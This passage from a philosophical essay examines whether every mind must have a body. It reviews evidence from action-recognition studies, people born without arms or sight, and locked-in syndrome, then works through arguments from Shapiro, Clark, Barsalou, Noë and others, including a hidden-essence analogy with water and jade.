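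No laboratory found a reliable effect. After a "towards" sentence, native English speakers took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to release the key when the response was towards the body and 1,929 when it was away. After an "away" sentence, they took 1,941 and 1,942. Matching the movement to the sentence therefore did not make them faster. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any effect below 2.5% as negligible, and the 95% confidence interval for native speakers ran from about −0.6% to 0.4%.

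*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), a consensus paper on embodiment and language, points out that the results from almost every laboratory have two peaks. Some participants show the expected effect and others show its opposite, so the effects cancel out in the average. The paper suggests that the complicated procedure may explain this.

The two peaks may simply reflect how the sentences were paired with the movements. Morey and colleagues divided participants among four lists, each with different pairings. The recordings lasted between one and two seconds, and timing began at the start of each sentence. If one list happened to pair the shorter sentences with matching movements, everyone who received it would seem to show the effect, and everyone who received the reverse pairing would seem to show the opposite. An exploratory analysis by Morey and colleagues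 suggests that differences between sentences may explain part of the effect's unreliability, but it does not prove that these differences produced the two peaks.

Even if the effect were real, it would be unclear what it shows. *Sentence-based mental simulations* (2022) notes that participants might be responding to the last words they read, such as "to you", rather than rehearsing the whole event. *The action-sentence compatibility effect in third person action sentence comprehension* (2025) still treats the effect as essential evidence for embodied cognition, but acknowledges recent signs that it is unstable, particularly in sentences about third persons.

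Morey and colleagues warn against concluding that embodied theories of language have failed, since other behavioural experiments and brain imaging suggest that the motor system is involved. That seems right for human language. The outcome matters much less for claims about every mind, because even the original 155-millisecond effect would show only that a person's motor system affects how quickly they make a judgment. A mind without a motor system might make the same judgment without being sped up or slowed down.

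### Recognising actions without arms

According to motor simulation theories, we recognise other people's actions by covertly imitating them in our own motor systems. In the strongest versions, nobody could recognise actions efficiently in any other way. People born without arms are a good test of this claim, because they have never used arms to wave or play a guitar, and the available evidence suggests that their motor cortex has no region devoted to the missing limbs.

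Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, revisit their 2016 study of five such people. In that study, all five recognised mimed arm actions as well as anyone else. When they saw only moving dots at the actor's joints, three had particular trouble with arm actions, but the other two did not. From those two, the researchers had concluded that vision can be enough to recognise actions without motor simulation, even in such extreme conditions.

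They changed part of that conclusion after testing three more participants, for a total of eight, and comparing them with 27 people with ordinary arms. Everyone watched progressively longer clips of an actress miming 20 actions until they could name each one. The participants born without arms did at least as well as the comparison group, needing a median of 4.3 steps against 4.7. They had more trouble with arm actions shown as dots. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20, against 14 in the comparison group. On 20 actions that did not depend on the arms, the medians were 18 and 17. The eighth participant, who had no legs either, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, nearly everybody recognised them all.

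Covert imitation therefore probably helps when an action is hard to make out. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare it to lip-reading, which we can do without but which helps us understand speech when listening is difficult.

The eight people described as "born without arms" had different bodies. Three had no arm on either side, one had normal, working hands a few centimetres below the shoulders, and others had partial hands or a few fingers. Someone with working hands has presumably used scissors, so their ability to recognise a mime of cutting is weak evidence that motor experience is unnecessary. But one of the three with no arms was among the original five, who all did normally on the mimed actions, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that motor experience is necessary.

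Another experiment with a man born without arms shows how easily one can attribute to the body an effect that has another source. In this test, people judge whether drawings show left or right hands. They take longer when it would be awkward to put their own hand in the position shown, and psychologists commonly took this as a sign that people imagine moving their own hands. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* (2012) reports that the man was as fast and accurate as other people, and that awkward positions slowed him down too. He had never had hands or felt phantom ones. The delay therefore need not come from imagined movement, in him or perhaps in anyone else. A later study, which Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite, found unusual results with more complex positions in people born with one malformed hand, so motor experience may matter for the harder drawings.

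Other cases concern people who lost a capacity they once had. A patient known as J.R. continued to recognise actions normally for three years while the parts of the brain that control movement wasted away. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* (2018) found that people with paraplegia recognise the sounds of leg actions as efficiently as other people do. These cases count against the claim that recognising an action requires a working motor system now, but not against the claim that it requires having had one in the past, because J.R. had moved normally before the illness and the people with paraplegia had presumably walked before their injuries.

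### Colour without sight

People born blind know a good deal about colour. In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to share a colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects. These findings are closer to the reverse of John Locke's view that blind people might learn isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour.

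People blind from birth have no visual experience of colour and so, on most views, do not know what red looks like. They still have hearing and touch, and they can talk with people who can see. The participants had learned about colour through these remaining senses. The findings therefore count against the claim that one can reason about a property only after sensing it, but not against the claim that a thinker must have some sense or other.

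### Paralysis and locked-in syndrome

Some early behaviourists believed that thinking consisted of slight movements, mainly of the speech muscles. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith let colleagues paralyse him with a drug derived from curare, which blocks signals from the nerves to the muscles. They gave him far more than was needed to stop his breathing, and ventilated him artificially. He stayed awake and could later describe what had happened while he was paralysed. It is hard to see how his thinking could have consisted of movements he could not make. But he could still hear and feel, his heart was beating, and he had moved normally all his life until then.

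Locked-in syndrome is a similar condition that can last for years. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves a person awake but unable to speak or move anything except the eyes and eyelids. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book in this state by blinking. Some people with motor neurone disease eventually lose control of their eyes as well. Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer suggested in 2008 that goal-directed thinking might die out in such people, because nothing they intend has any effect.

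*Spelling Interface Using Intracortical Signals in a Completely Locked-in Patient*, by Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues (2022), describes a man who had lost reliable control of his eyes but could still spell out sentences by changing the activity of brain cells near implanted electrodes, guided by a tone. His goal-directed thinking had not died out. But the implant had given his intentions an effect again, so his case does not show what would have happened without it.

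Miriam Kyselo and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who are enactivists, argue in *Locked-in Syndrome* (2015) that the syndrome is a problem for other embodied theories. If cognition depends on skilled movement, people who can hardly move should have lost much of their cognition, but most of it remains intact. A defender of these theories can answer that cognition depends on the movements people made before the syndrome, but this implies that the body contributed to their thinking in the past and has no part in it now.

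Kyselo and Di Paolo answer that having a body means being a system that maintains itself, which does not require movement. They define cognition as sense-making, in which an organism treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own continued existence. On this view, a paralyzed person still has both embodiment and cognition. For example, someone who blinks to have the window closed is still responding to the cold as bad for them.

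This reply is fair because enactivists had tied cognition to self-maintenance before anyone raised locked-in syndrome against them. But every living patient has a self-maintaining body, so no patient could refute the theory, and testing it would require something that might think but is not alive.

### What remains in every case

| Case | What is missing | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Born without arms (the clearest cases) | All movement and feeling in the arms, past and present | The other senses, the face and trunk, and usually the legs |
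| Born with a paralysed face | Facial movement, past and present | Sight, and movement elsewhere in the body |
| Paraplegia | Control of the legs, and usually feeling in them | The arms, hearing and sight, and earlier experience of walking |
| Born blind | Sight, past and present | Movement, all the other senses, and language |
| Muscle-blocking drugs without anaesthetic | Voluntary movement, for a short time | Sensation, a beating heart, and a lifetime of moving |
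| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement, often for years | Hearing, usually sight and some touch, eye movements in most cases, and earlier experience |

People can think without arms, without sight or without voluntary movement, but it does not follow that anyone could think without every bodily capacity at once. Similarly, an aeroplane that can fly with any one of its four engines shut down may not be able to fly with all four shut down. Every case in the table is consistent with the claim that a thinker needs at least one source of bodily experience, no matter which.

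Testing whether a mind needs senses would take a person who had never had any. Chalmers knows of no human being who has lacked all senses from birth, counting the bodily senses. People sometimes mention Helen Keller, but she was not born deaf or blind, and she could touch, smell, taste and feel her own body. Even a person who had never sensed anything would still have a living body.

That body does much more than sense and move. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, Barsalou (2020) urges researchers to stop equating embodiment with action and to find out what hormones, immunity, circulation, breathing and digestion contribute. None of the people described above lacked these functions, with the possible exception of Smith, whose colleagues did his breathing for him. The human exceptions are strong evidence against narrow claims, such as that recognising an action requires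 having performed it or that consciousness requires the ability to move, but they are hardly any evidence against the claim that a thinker needs some kind of body.

### Are human concepts sensory?

When people read a verb such as *kick*, motor regions of their brains often become active. Barsalou's grounded view is that understanding the verb partly consists in reusing those regions. The cognitive neuroscientist Bradford Mahon holds instead that people first process the concept in an amodal format, and that activity may then spread to sensory and motor regions if the context requires it. He writes that the mind must have "something like a clutch", which lets people think without engaging their representations of the body and the world.

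Brain scans alone have not decided between the two accounts, because both allow the motor regions to become active. Mahon and others therefore cite patients with brain damage. Some have trouble moving but still understand words for actions, while others move normally but have trouble with the concepts. This suggests that the concepts and the motor abilities are separate.

Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, replies that a patient who has lost motor information about kicking may rely instead on what kicking looks like, or on associations between words. He complains that his opponents count every failed prediction of his view as support for theirs, without explaining what amodal symbols are or how they work. But he accepts that if researchers test carefully and rule out compensation, they should find that serious damage to a sensory or motor system affects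 a person's concepts somehow.

The complaint is reasonable, but the appeal to compensation weakens his position too. If visual information can stand in for motor information, then motor information isn't essential to understanding the verb, and he can claim only that understanding draws on some sense or other. As with the four-engined aeroplane, studying damage to one system at a time cannot test that claim.

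Part of the disagreement may also be verbal. Alex Martin, whom Mahon and Barsalou each claim as an ally, has been asking people who use "amodal" what they mean by it. According to Barsalou, they overwhelmingly mean "multimodal", that is, combining several senses. Chalmers describes a current consensus that modal and amodal representations both have central roles in human cognition, with the evidence on mathematics strongly favouring amodal ones. If some of the researchers in that consensus use "amodal" to mean "multimodal", the consensus conflicts less with Barsalou's view than it appears to.

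Barsalou's position is also milder than critics tend to suggest. He has never held that concepts reduce to sensory and motor representations, and in 1999 he was already basing abstract concepts on simulations that combine physical events with introspective ones. He prefers the word "grounded" to "embodied", and he thinks most researchers who share his approach believe that embodiment may be irrelevant during much cognitive processing. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) likewise states that concepts can be grounded in more than the body, including in regularities in the environment such as the constant downward pull of gravity.

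If Mahon is right, people think in a non-sensory format, which refutes the claim that every thinker's concepts must be sensory in format. This would not show that a thinker could do without senses, because people may acquire their non-sensory concepts by looking and touching. If Barsalou is right, human concepts depend to some extent on the senses, but whether every thinker's concepts must do so remains open.

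The claim that Barsalou thinks AI systems might have amodal concepts rests on a brief aside. In the passage Chalmers cites, Barsalou is discussing the philosopher Edouard Machery's proposal that people think in amodal symbols and pass the results to their sensory and motor systems when they have to deal with the world. Barsalou writes that "perhaps this is a way to build a robot", though not the smarter and more interesting robots of the previous 30 years. He bets that the human brain does not work this way.

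Barsalou concedes here that a machine might run on amodal symbols, which is roughly what Chalmers reports. But he does not say the machine would think, and the "perhaps" may be partly a joke aimed at Machery. The robot would also need sensors and motors, because on Machery's proposal the symbols need something to pass their results to.

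## If the body is part of the human mind, must every mind have a body?

Experiments on people mostly show that the body affects thinking. Many 4E authors make the stronger claim that the body is part of human thinking, a relation philosophers call constitution. This claim seems to give better support for the conclusion that every mind needs a body, because we can often replace one cause with another, but a part seems harder to do without.

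The distinction between causes and parts is fairly clear in simple cases. A chess player's heart supplies her brain with blood, so it helps to cause her choice of move, but hardly anyone would call the heartbeat part of the choosing. If she finds the move by shifting pieces around on a spare board, a 4E theorist may say that the shifting is part of her thinking, though critics often deny this. Clark reports that the philosopher Ned Block suspects 4E theorists of often mistaking causes for parts. Clark accepts that they need to answer him, although he admits that the distinction itself is troublesome.

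The body could be an indispensable part of all human thinking while other thinkers managed without one. The wooden hull of HMS *Victory* is part of the ship and not merely a cause of it, yet shipyards also build ships out of steel. Even if a steel vessel of the same design would have been a different ship from *Victory*, it would still have been a ship.

In symbols, the premise is ∀x((Hx ∧ Tx) → Px), where Hx means "x is human", Tx means "x thinks", and Px means "x's body is part of x's thinking". Replacing "depends on the body" with "has the body as a part" leaves the premise restricted to humans and does not add the necessity operator (□) that the claim "every mind must have a body" needs.

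A defender of the unrestricted claim can also use the ship example. A ship need not be wooden, but it does need some sort of hull, and the defender can say that human flesh is like the wood and having a body is like having a hull. This may be right. But we know that ships need hulls because we know what a ship is. It carries things across water, so it has to keep the water out. We did not learn this from the wood in the *Victory*. To show that a body is like a hull, the defender would need a comparable account of what thinking is.

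### Human vision and the human body

In *The Mind Incarnate*, Shapiro (2004) attacks what he calls the separability thesis, that a humanlike mind could exist in a very unhumanlike body. *Corkscrews and kites; vats and bodies* (2007), a review of the book, separates two ideas within this thesis. The first, which Shapiro calls body-neutrality, is that "characteristics of bodies make no difference to the kind of mind one possesses". On this view, the mind is like a computer program, which we can specify without mentioning the hardware. The second is that the brain is a self-contained organ and the body is little more than its antenna.

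Shapiro's evidence comes from perception. When we turn our heads, nearby objects shift against the background, which tells us how far away they are. Shapiro counts the head movement as a step in seeing, just like the brain's comparison of the images from the two eyes. His 2007 summary of the field adds an example from hearing. We locate sounds partly by differences between what reaches each ear, and those differences depend on how far apart the ears are and how dense the head is. The auditory system need not represent the distance between the ears, because that distance already shapes the differences it uses. A spring scale likewise gives an object's weight without representing how far its spring has compressed.

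A traditional cognitive scientist can reply that head density is just information that the auditory system encodes, and Shapiro acknowledges that his side needs a better answer to this. But even if he is right about perception, his conclusion is only about humanlike minds. He argues that creatures built differently from us would have "non-human visual and auditory psychologies", which means they would still have psychologies. His argument gives us reason to doubt that a program on a server could hear as people do, but not that it could think.

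How much the argument supports even the humanlike-mind claim depends on what "like a human's" means. Someone who loses an eye can no longer compare two retinal images and has to rely on head movement and other cues. Strictly, her visual psychology has changed, but she still has a human mind. If the claim is that an exactly human mind needs an exactly human body, it is plausible but excludes little. Facts about parallax and ear spacing only weakly support a claim about every mind broadly similar to ours.

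Clark finds a similar ambiguity in Shapiro's statement that "human vision needs a human body". It might mean only that the human brain's procedures take advantage of the human body, which is true. It might also mean that nothing could judge depth as well as we do without eyes arranged like ours. Clark thinks this is false, and imagines a creature called Flicker, whose single eye darts from one side of its face to the other. With suitable adjustments to its brain, Flicker could carry out the same steps we do with two eyes. Or it might mean that depth would not look to Flicker the way it looks to us. That is harder to rule out, but it is a claim about what an experience is like rather than about who can have experiences.

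The book also argues against multiple realisation, the occurrence of one kind of mental state in physically different systems. Shapiro proposes instead that only a few kinds of brain could produce humanlike psychological capacities. According to the publisher's summary, his case against separability is the stronger of the two, but William Bechtel (2006), in a review of the book, considers the argument against multiple realisation by far the more significant. This disagreement matters little here because both of the claims Shapiro disputes, as he states them, are about humanlike minds.

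### Spheres without a front

Lakoff and Johnson's imaginary spherical beings illustrate the same limit for concepts. The beings float motionless in some medium and perceive equally in all directions, so Lakoff and Johnson argue that they would have no concepts of *front* and *back*. In an earlier version, the being lives outside any gravitational field, and Lakoff and Johnson ask what *up* could possibly mean to it. A being without these concepts would also lack the metaphors built on them. For example, without *up*, it could not think of happiness the way we do when we say that our spirits rise or sink.

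Shapiro allows that the spheres might still conceive of happiness in other terms, though their concept would differ from ours. Clark points out that if its meaning is different, it is unclear why we should call it a concept of happiness. There are two possibilities, and the spheres think under both. Perhaps their concept and ours share a core that does not come from posture, in which case the body contributes less than Lakoff and Johnson suggest. Or perhaps the spheres have no concept of happiness and think about something else.

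Clark also doubts that body shape fixes a creature's basic concepts, since the creature's surroundings and how its brain works contribute too. For instance, a motionless sphere in a steady current could learn to tell upstream from downstream, and might then describe good moods as "upstream".

The spheres have bodies, however odd, so extending the example to bodiless thinkers would require Lakoff and Johnson's claim that chains of metaphor must end in some basic concepts. That claim seems right, but it does not show that the basic concepts must be bodily. Many of them may be bodily in human beings. A different thinker might start from *same*, *more* or *cause*, and we would need a separate argument to show that nobody could grasp these without a body.

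### Different bodies, similar minds

The philosophers Liam Dempsey and Itay Shani defend what they call strong embodiment, the view that the details of a creature's body shape both how it thinks and what its experience is like. This seems to conflict with multiple realisation. If every bodily detail affects the mind, it is hard to see how a human being and an octopus could both be in pain.

Dempsey and Shani, in *Three misconceptions concerning strong embodiment*, reply that the conflict is a misconception. They oppose the view that creatures with radically different bodies could have similar, or even identical, mental lives, provided their bodies did certain things fast enough. They accept that two creatures with different bodies might be somewhat alike mentally, when described abstractly enough, if many of their actions served the same ends. They deny only that the match could be exact,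 so a human and an octopus could both be in pain, but their pain could not be exactly alike.

This makes strong embodiment more believable, but also shows how far it is from the unrestricted claim. On this view, minds vary with bodies, but that leaves open what happens when there is no body.

Skorburg's *Pragmatism, Embodiment, and Extension* quotes a 2013 paper in which Dempsey and Shani describe experience and embodiment as "lawfully interdependent". They apply this to coherent streams of consciousness in normal circumstances, where agents can use their bodies freely. Such a law could hold without making a body necessary for experience. The pitch of a violin depends by law on the length and tension of its strings, but an organ produces pitch without strings. The law would rule out bodiless experience only if it covered everything that has experiences, and the evidence for it comes from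 creatures with bodies.

### What the body is for

Dempsey and Shani are replying to Clark, who argues that the embodied approach contains two ideas that are in tension. The first is that the body makes a special contribution to the mind, so that details of human anatomy or action are essential to at least some human mental states. The second is extended functionalism. Functionalism defines a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to behaviour. In extended functionalism, the system that does these things may include the body and the surroundings as well as the brain. On this view, the body matters as the means by which human beings happen to put the larger system together.

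Clark illustrates the contrast with three accountants. Ada works through long columns of figures by jotting down intermediate results and glancing back at them. Adder, a snakelike creature lying on a large touch-sensitive screen, does the same thing by wriggling to produce symbols it can feel. Odder does internally some of what the other two do by acting and perceiving. According to extended functionalism, all three may be in the same mental states as far as accounting is concerned, because they carry out the same procedure.

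Clark thinks that Shapiro moves too quickly from the claim that bodily structures and actions can take part in a mental process to the claim that having the same mental state requires the same bodily structures and actions. Ada's hands are part of her accounting, but Adder does without hands. In another version of the argument, which Skorburg quotes, Clark says that if an experience depends on some quirk of our bodies, we can infer at most that creatures like us would not have had it without that quirk.

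Odder comes closest to being a counterexample to the claim that every mind must have a body, since its brain has taken over work that Ada does with her hands. If a brain or a computer could take over all such work, the result would be a thinker without a body. Clark doesn't claim that this is possible. Odder still has a body, and showing that a brain can take over some of the work does not prove that it can take over all of it. Stapleton, in *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, notes that functionalism implies multiple realisation only if other materials can carry out the necessary processes. Someone who thinks every mind must have a body could therefore accept functionalism and still argue that only a body can carry out those processes.

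Clark also makes an exception for a few experiences, chiefly of location and orientation, because he finds it plausible that a readiness to act is part of them. Even in these cases, he sees no reason to think that two creatures with the same experience must have broadly the same body.

In *Embodied Cognition and the Extended Mind*, Wheeler describes a robot that shows how hard it can be to tell the two ideas apart in practice. The robot had to stay close to large cylinders and avoid small ones, which is difficult because a small cylinder nearby can produce similar sensor readings to a large one farther away. Clark and Chris Thornton had proposed that systems solve such problems by recoding the input internally until a usable pattern appears. Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer instead let simple robot controllers evolve, and most of them came to drive the robot in circles. Circling gave the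 sensors a regular pattern that was easy to learn, so no internal recoding was necessary.

The robots can be described as finding a solution that only something with a suitable body could use, or as moving in a way that did the same job as Thornton and Clark's recoding. Wheeler thinks the experiment fits both descriptions, and that we need a philosophical argument to choose between them. To assess the unrestricted claim, however, we only need to ask whether the internal method also works. If it does, a system that cannot move has another way to solve the problem.

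### Help from outside the head

The case for embedded cognition gives even less support to the claim that every mind needs a body. People doing a jigsaw usually pick up the pieces, turn them round and try them in the gaps. They could in principle work out where the pieces go before touching any, though few could keep this up for long. Ballard's participants likewise looked back at a pattern of blocks to avoid remembering it. Clark's explanation is that evolved creatures avoid demanding storage and processing when they can use the world instead. But a thinker with plenty of memory would have less need to do this, and the fact that acting saves mental work doesn't show that the work is impossible without acting.

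The argument for extended cognition goes further, since it counts things outside the body as parts of a mind. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers imagined Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up its address, on 53rd Street, in the notebook. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

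They rely on what is now called the parity principle, on which a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily count it as part of thinking were it inside the head. Critics object that notebooks are not much like memories, which can blend and interfere with one another in a way that written notes do not. Wheeler answers that we should imagine whatever the notebook does going on inside Otto's head, rather than compare the notebook with Inga's brain, and ask whether we would then call it part of his thinking. If we would, its actual location should not count against it.

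On either reading, the argument starts from the idea that something could count as thinking while going on entirely inside a head. Chalmers points out that the argument assumes that some thinking is not extended. It therefore cannot show that all thinking is extended. Anyone who used it to show that would have to conclude that nothing inside a head is ever thinking by itself, and would then have no standard for judging the notebook. Wheeler adds that the argument works only if the same kind of mental state can occur in both extended and unextended forms, which means that the argument assumes multiple realisation.

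This assumption does not give us a bodiless thinker, because Inga has a body even though her memory is unextended. The parity argument does not support the claim that every thinker must have a body, and its emphasis on what a process does, wherever it happens, makes that claim harder to defend.

### A hidden essence

A better argument from constitution to necessity borrows from the philosophy of chemistry. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water was H2O. On the view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made standard in the 1970s, chemists discovered what water is, and so discovered something true of water in every possible world. If the lakes of a distant planet held a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else, which Putnam called XYZ, that liquid would not be water, however much it resembled water. It is metaphysically necessary that water is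 H2O, just as it is that gold has atomic number 79.

Chalmers considers an argument of this kind about thinking and the senses. Adapted to the body, it goes like this:

> Every clear case of thinking involves a certain underlying process, E. Thinking is E, so nothing in any possible world thinks without E. The body is an essential part of E, so nothing in any possible world thinks without a body.

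The argument is valid, and it relies on constitution rather than causation. If the body merely caused E, something else might cause E in another thinker, but nothing else can take the place of an essential part of E. The argument also explains why studying human beings might tell us about all minds, just as chemists learned what water is without testing every lake in the universe.

But the argument needs much more than the claim that the body is part of human thinking. Its second premise is that thinking has a hidden essence, and that E is that essence. No experiment on people could establish this unless we already knew that thinking, like water, has a hidden essence.

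### Water or jade?

Jade, unlike water, is two different substances. People carved and traded it for centuries as if it were one kind of stone, until the French mineralogist Alexis Damour distinguished the two in 1863. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, usually with some iron. Nobody concluded that one of them had never been jade, and the word is still used for both.

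A body may be essential to human minds without being essential to every mind. Similarly, a chemist who had analysed only jadeite would have found aluminium in every sample. She would have been right to conclude that jadeite cannot exist without aluminium, but wrong to infer that all jade must contain it.

There are at least two reasons to expect thinking to be more like jade. One is that there may be no bodily ingredient common to all human thinking. Chalmers argues that the evidence supports the view that some thinking includes bodily processes better than the view that all of it does. Arithmetic is the obvious difficulty for the stronger view. If adding two and two has no bodily part, then no bodily process is essential to thinking, and we can conclude this without considering non-human minds.

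The other reason is that E has to be present in every clear case, which presumably includes some animals. Suppose octopuses think. Their nervous systems evolved largely separately from ours, and they have eight arms and no bones. They lack E if we describe it in terms of human anatomy, but if we describe it abstractly enough to include them, say as the use of feedback from one's own actions, a machine may have it too. A defender has to find a description that includes octopuses but excludes servers, and has to justify it on independent grounds.

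We can also consider a case in which E is missing. Suppose doctors discover that a friend who argues, makes plans and regrets things makes judgments that, unlike everyone else's, involve no bodily process outside her brain. We would conclude that thinking doesn't require that process, not that she had never had a thought. We are much more willing to stop calling a clear liquid water when it turns out not to be H2O.

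A defender can fairly reply that nephrite was among the stones people had always called jade, whereas XYZ was never in any of our lakes. Likewise, the friend is one of the people from whom we learned the word "think", and a machine is not. If all the thinkers we learned the word from share a bodily essence, a new machine may be more like XYZ than like nephrite, and our reluctance to deny that a friend thinks is little evidence that the machine does.

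That reply depends on whether "thinking" gets its meaning from samples, as "water" does, or from what thinkers do. "Clock" gets its meaning from what clocks do. All clocks were once sundials, water clocks or similarly simple devices, but nobody denied that quartz clocks were clocks because of what was inside them. Wheeler discusses a proposal by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that treats intelligence in much the same way. They held that general intelligence requires only a suitably organised physical system for manipulating symbols. Their proposal is disputed, but it shows that someone can seek a scientific account of what thinking is without expecting that account to include a body.

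### Schminking

Chalmers calls the mental counterpart of XYZ "schminking". A being that schminks meets every requirement for being a thinker that we can derive from the concept alone, but lacks the hidden essence, E. It may prove theorems, weigh evidence and change its mind, or do things that differ from these only in lacking E.

He has two replies to the suggestion that such a being doesn't think. The first is that it does, because the concept of thinking is not so tied to human beings. Martians could think even if they did so very differently from us. The second is that it hardly matters if the being "schminks" instead of thinking, because schminking is as good as thinking in many ways, and AI systems that schmink would be on a par with humans who think.

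A defender of the hidden essence can say that the first reply assumes what is in dispute. XYZ meets every requirement people could have set for water before they knew any chemistry, and it still isn't water. Chalmers offers the reply as his own view and doesn't claim to have proved it. But mental words may behave differently. Dove and Elpidorou, in *Embodied Conceivability*, set out Kripke's observation that the comparison with water doesn't hold for pain. It seems that water might not have been H2O because we are imagining some other liquid that looks like water. Pain can't be explained this way, because anything that feels just like pain is pain. Thinking is not simply a feeling, so the point may not apply to all of it, but it would be strange to say that a being isn't thinking when it seems to itself to be working out a sum.

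If the schminker concludes, as Descartes did, "I think, therefore I am", the hidden-essence view seems to imply that its premise is false. We might then wonder how we know that we are not schminking ourselves. The defender can avoid this problem by saying that "think" means thinking when we say it and schminking when the schminkers say it, so both groups speak truly. But then the schminkers could discover, by the same method, that nothing in any possible world schminks without *their* hidden essence, and could announce that human beings don't "think". It is hard to see why either group's announcement should trouble the other.

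Chalmers's second reply gives the defender more to work with, because whether one thing is "as good as" another depends on the purpose. If Putnam's story is right, XYZ is as good as water for drinking but useless for extracting hydrogen. Schminking would be as good as thinking for checking a proof. But if E is also what makes thinking conscious, or what gives a thinker something at stake, a schminker could match our reasoning and still lack what many people care about most when they ask whether a machine has a mind. This is probably the defender's best answer. Its weakness is that it relies on consciousness instead of the essence of thinking. Chalmers stipulates that his pure thinkers are conscious, and if a conscious schminker is possible, refusing to call its activity "thinking" takes away very little. The defender therefore has to show that consciousness itself needs a body.

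Without that further step, even a successful hidden-essence argument would have modest practical consequences. It is metaphysically impossible to make water from anything but hydrogen and oxygen, but people can still make other drinks.

Chalmers describes his own case as far from conclusive, and allows that someone may yet discover a deep essence that connects at least human thought to the senses. Someone may likewise discover one that connects it to the body. A defender of the view that every mind must have a body needs to find a process that is present in octopuses and in people who cannot move, has the body as an essential part, and explains why both count as having minds, as H2O explains why water freezes and dissolves salt. The two most developed candidates are a perceiver's skill in moving and a living thing's maintenance of itself.

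## Must anything that perceives a world have a body?

Arguments that the body is part of the human mind start with human beings, so they are hard to extend to other minds. Some arguments about perception avoid this problem because they are about what any perceiver needs in order to see a line as straight, hear a sound as coming from the left, or have a point of view at all. Their premises need not mention human beings, so if they work, they apply to Martians and machines as much as to us.

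### Seeing a straight line

In sensorimotor theory, seeing is a way of exploring that relies on practical knowledge of how sensory input changes as the perceiver moves. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë call these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the *Titanic* by remote control. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the screens and dials no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can still work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the sonar.

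The brain is in a similar position, because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye. O'Regan and Noë suggest that a signal counts as visual because of how it changes. It shifts when the eyes rotate, expands when the body moves forward and goes blank during a blink. Blinking does not affect sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

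O'Regan and Noë's main example is a long horizontal line. The back of the eye is curved, so when we look at the middle of the line, its image falls along a great arc inside the eyeball. If we then look at a point above the line, the image moves to a different arc, which would look bent if we flattened the retina, and falls on cells that pick up much less colour. On the traditional view, the brain has to correct these distortions before we can see that the line is straight. O'Regan and Noë think no correction is necessary, because this is how the image of a straight line behaves in a round eye, and knowing how it behaves is part of seeing the line.

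When the eye moves *along* the line, however, a long enough line stimulates the same receptors before and after the movement. This would be true even if the retina were corrugated or the optic nerve scrambled, because any straight line matches itself when it slides along its own length.

A creature would therefore need a round eye to be familiar with the bending, but it could discover that nothing changes by moving any kind of sensor along a line.

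### A body like ours, or any body

In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë concludes that anything that perceives as we do must have a body like ours. This is the humanlike-mind claim applied to perception, and it leaves room for creatures that perceive in other ways. In *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006), he also makes the wider claim that only a creature with certain bodily skills could perceive at all, because perceiving is a kind of skilled bodily activity. A counterexample to the wider claim would have to perceive without any bodily skills, which rules out bats and octopuses because they have skills of their own.

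If sensation without skill is not perception, there should be people who have visual sensations but cannot see. Noë calls this condition experiential blindness and finds it in people born with cataracts who had them removed as adults. One patient, S.B., turned towards his surgeon's voice and saw a blur, which he took to be a face only because he knew voices come from faces. Noë concedes that such patients may simply have abnormal sensations, since the visual parts of their brains had gone unused for so long.

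He therefore relies more on experiments with distorting goggles. K, a subject of the psychologist Ivo Kohler, wore prisms that delivered sharp, detailed light to his eyes but from the wrong directions. When he moved his head, walls slanted, trucks bent and houses seemed to topple. In such experiments, people who keep moving about gradually adapt until the world looks normal. When K took the goggles off, the distortions returned, although his eyes were receiving light exactly as they had before the experiment. What he saw therefore depended on what he was used to as well as on the stimulation.

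But K could still recognise trucks and houses, as Noë acknowledges, so he could see, though badly. He had trouble because his movements had effects he did not expect. A creature that had never moved would have no such expectations, so the experiment does not show that it would see nothing.

Noë's other evidence has similar limits. Richard Held and Alan Hein harnessed two kittens to a carousel. One walked and pulled the other, which hung in the air, so both saw the same things go past. Only the kitten that walked developed normal depth perception. This suggests that kittens' depth perception depends on their having moved themselves in the past, but the finding concerns depth rather than sight as a whole. Noë also points out that images fade from view when experimenters hold them still on the retina. But making the image flicker restores it, so the receptors seem to need change, whether or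 not the perceiver's own movement causes it.

Noë supports the claim about all perceivers with a thought experiment. Suppose you are blind and deaf, and have no sense of your position or movement, so you cannot move at all. Your skin still works, and someone presses a warm spoon against your thigh. Noë suspects you would feel warmth, but would not feel it on your thigh. He thinks you cannot feel where a sensation is unless you have some grasp of how it would change if you moved. Similarly, no single sensation feels like a rectangle. People feel that a box is rectangular because they touch its corners in a certain order as they move their hands around it.

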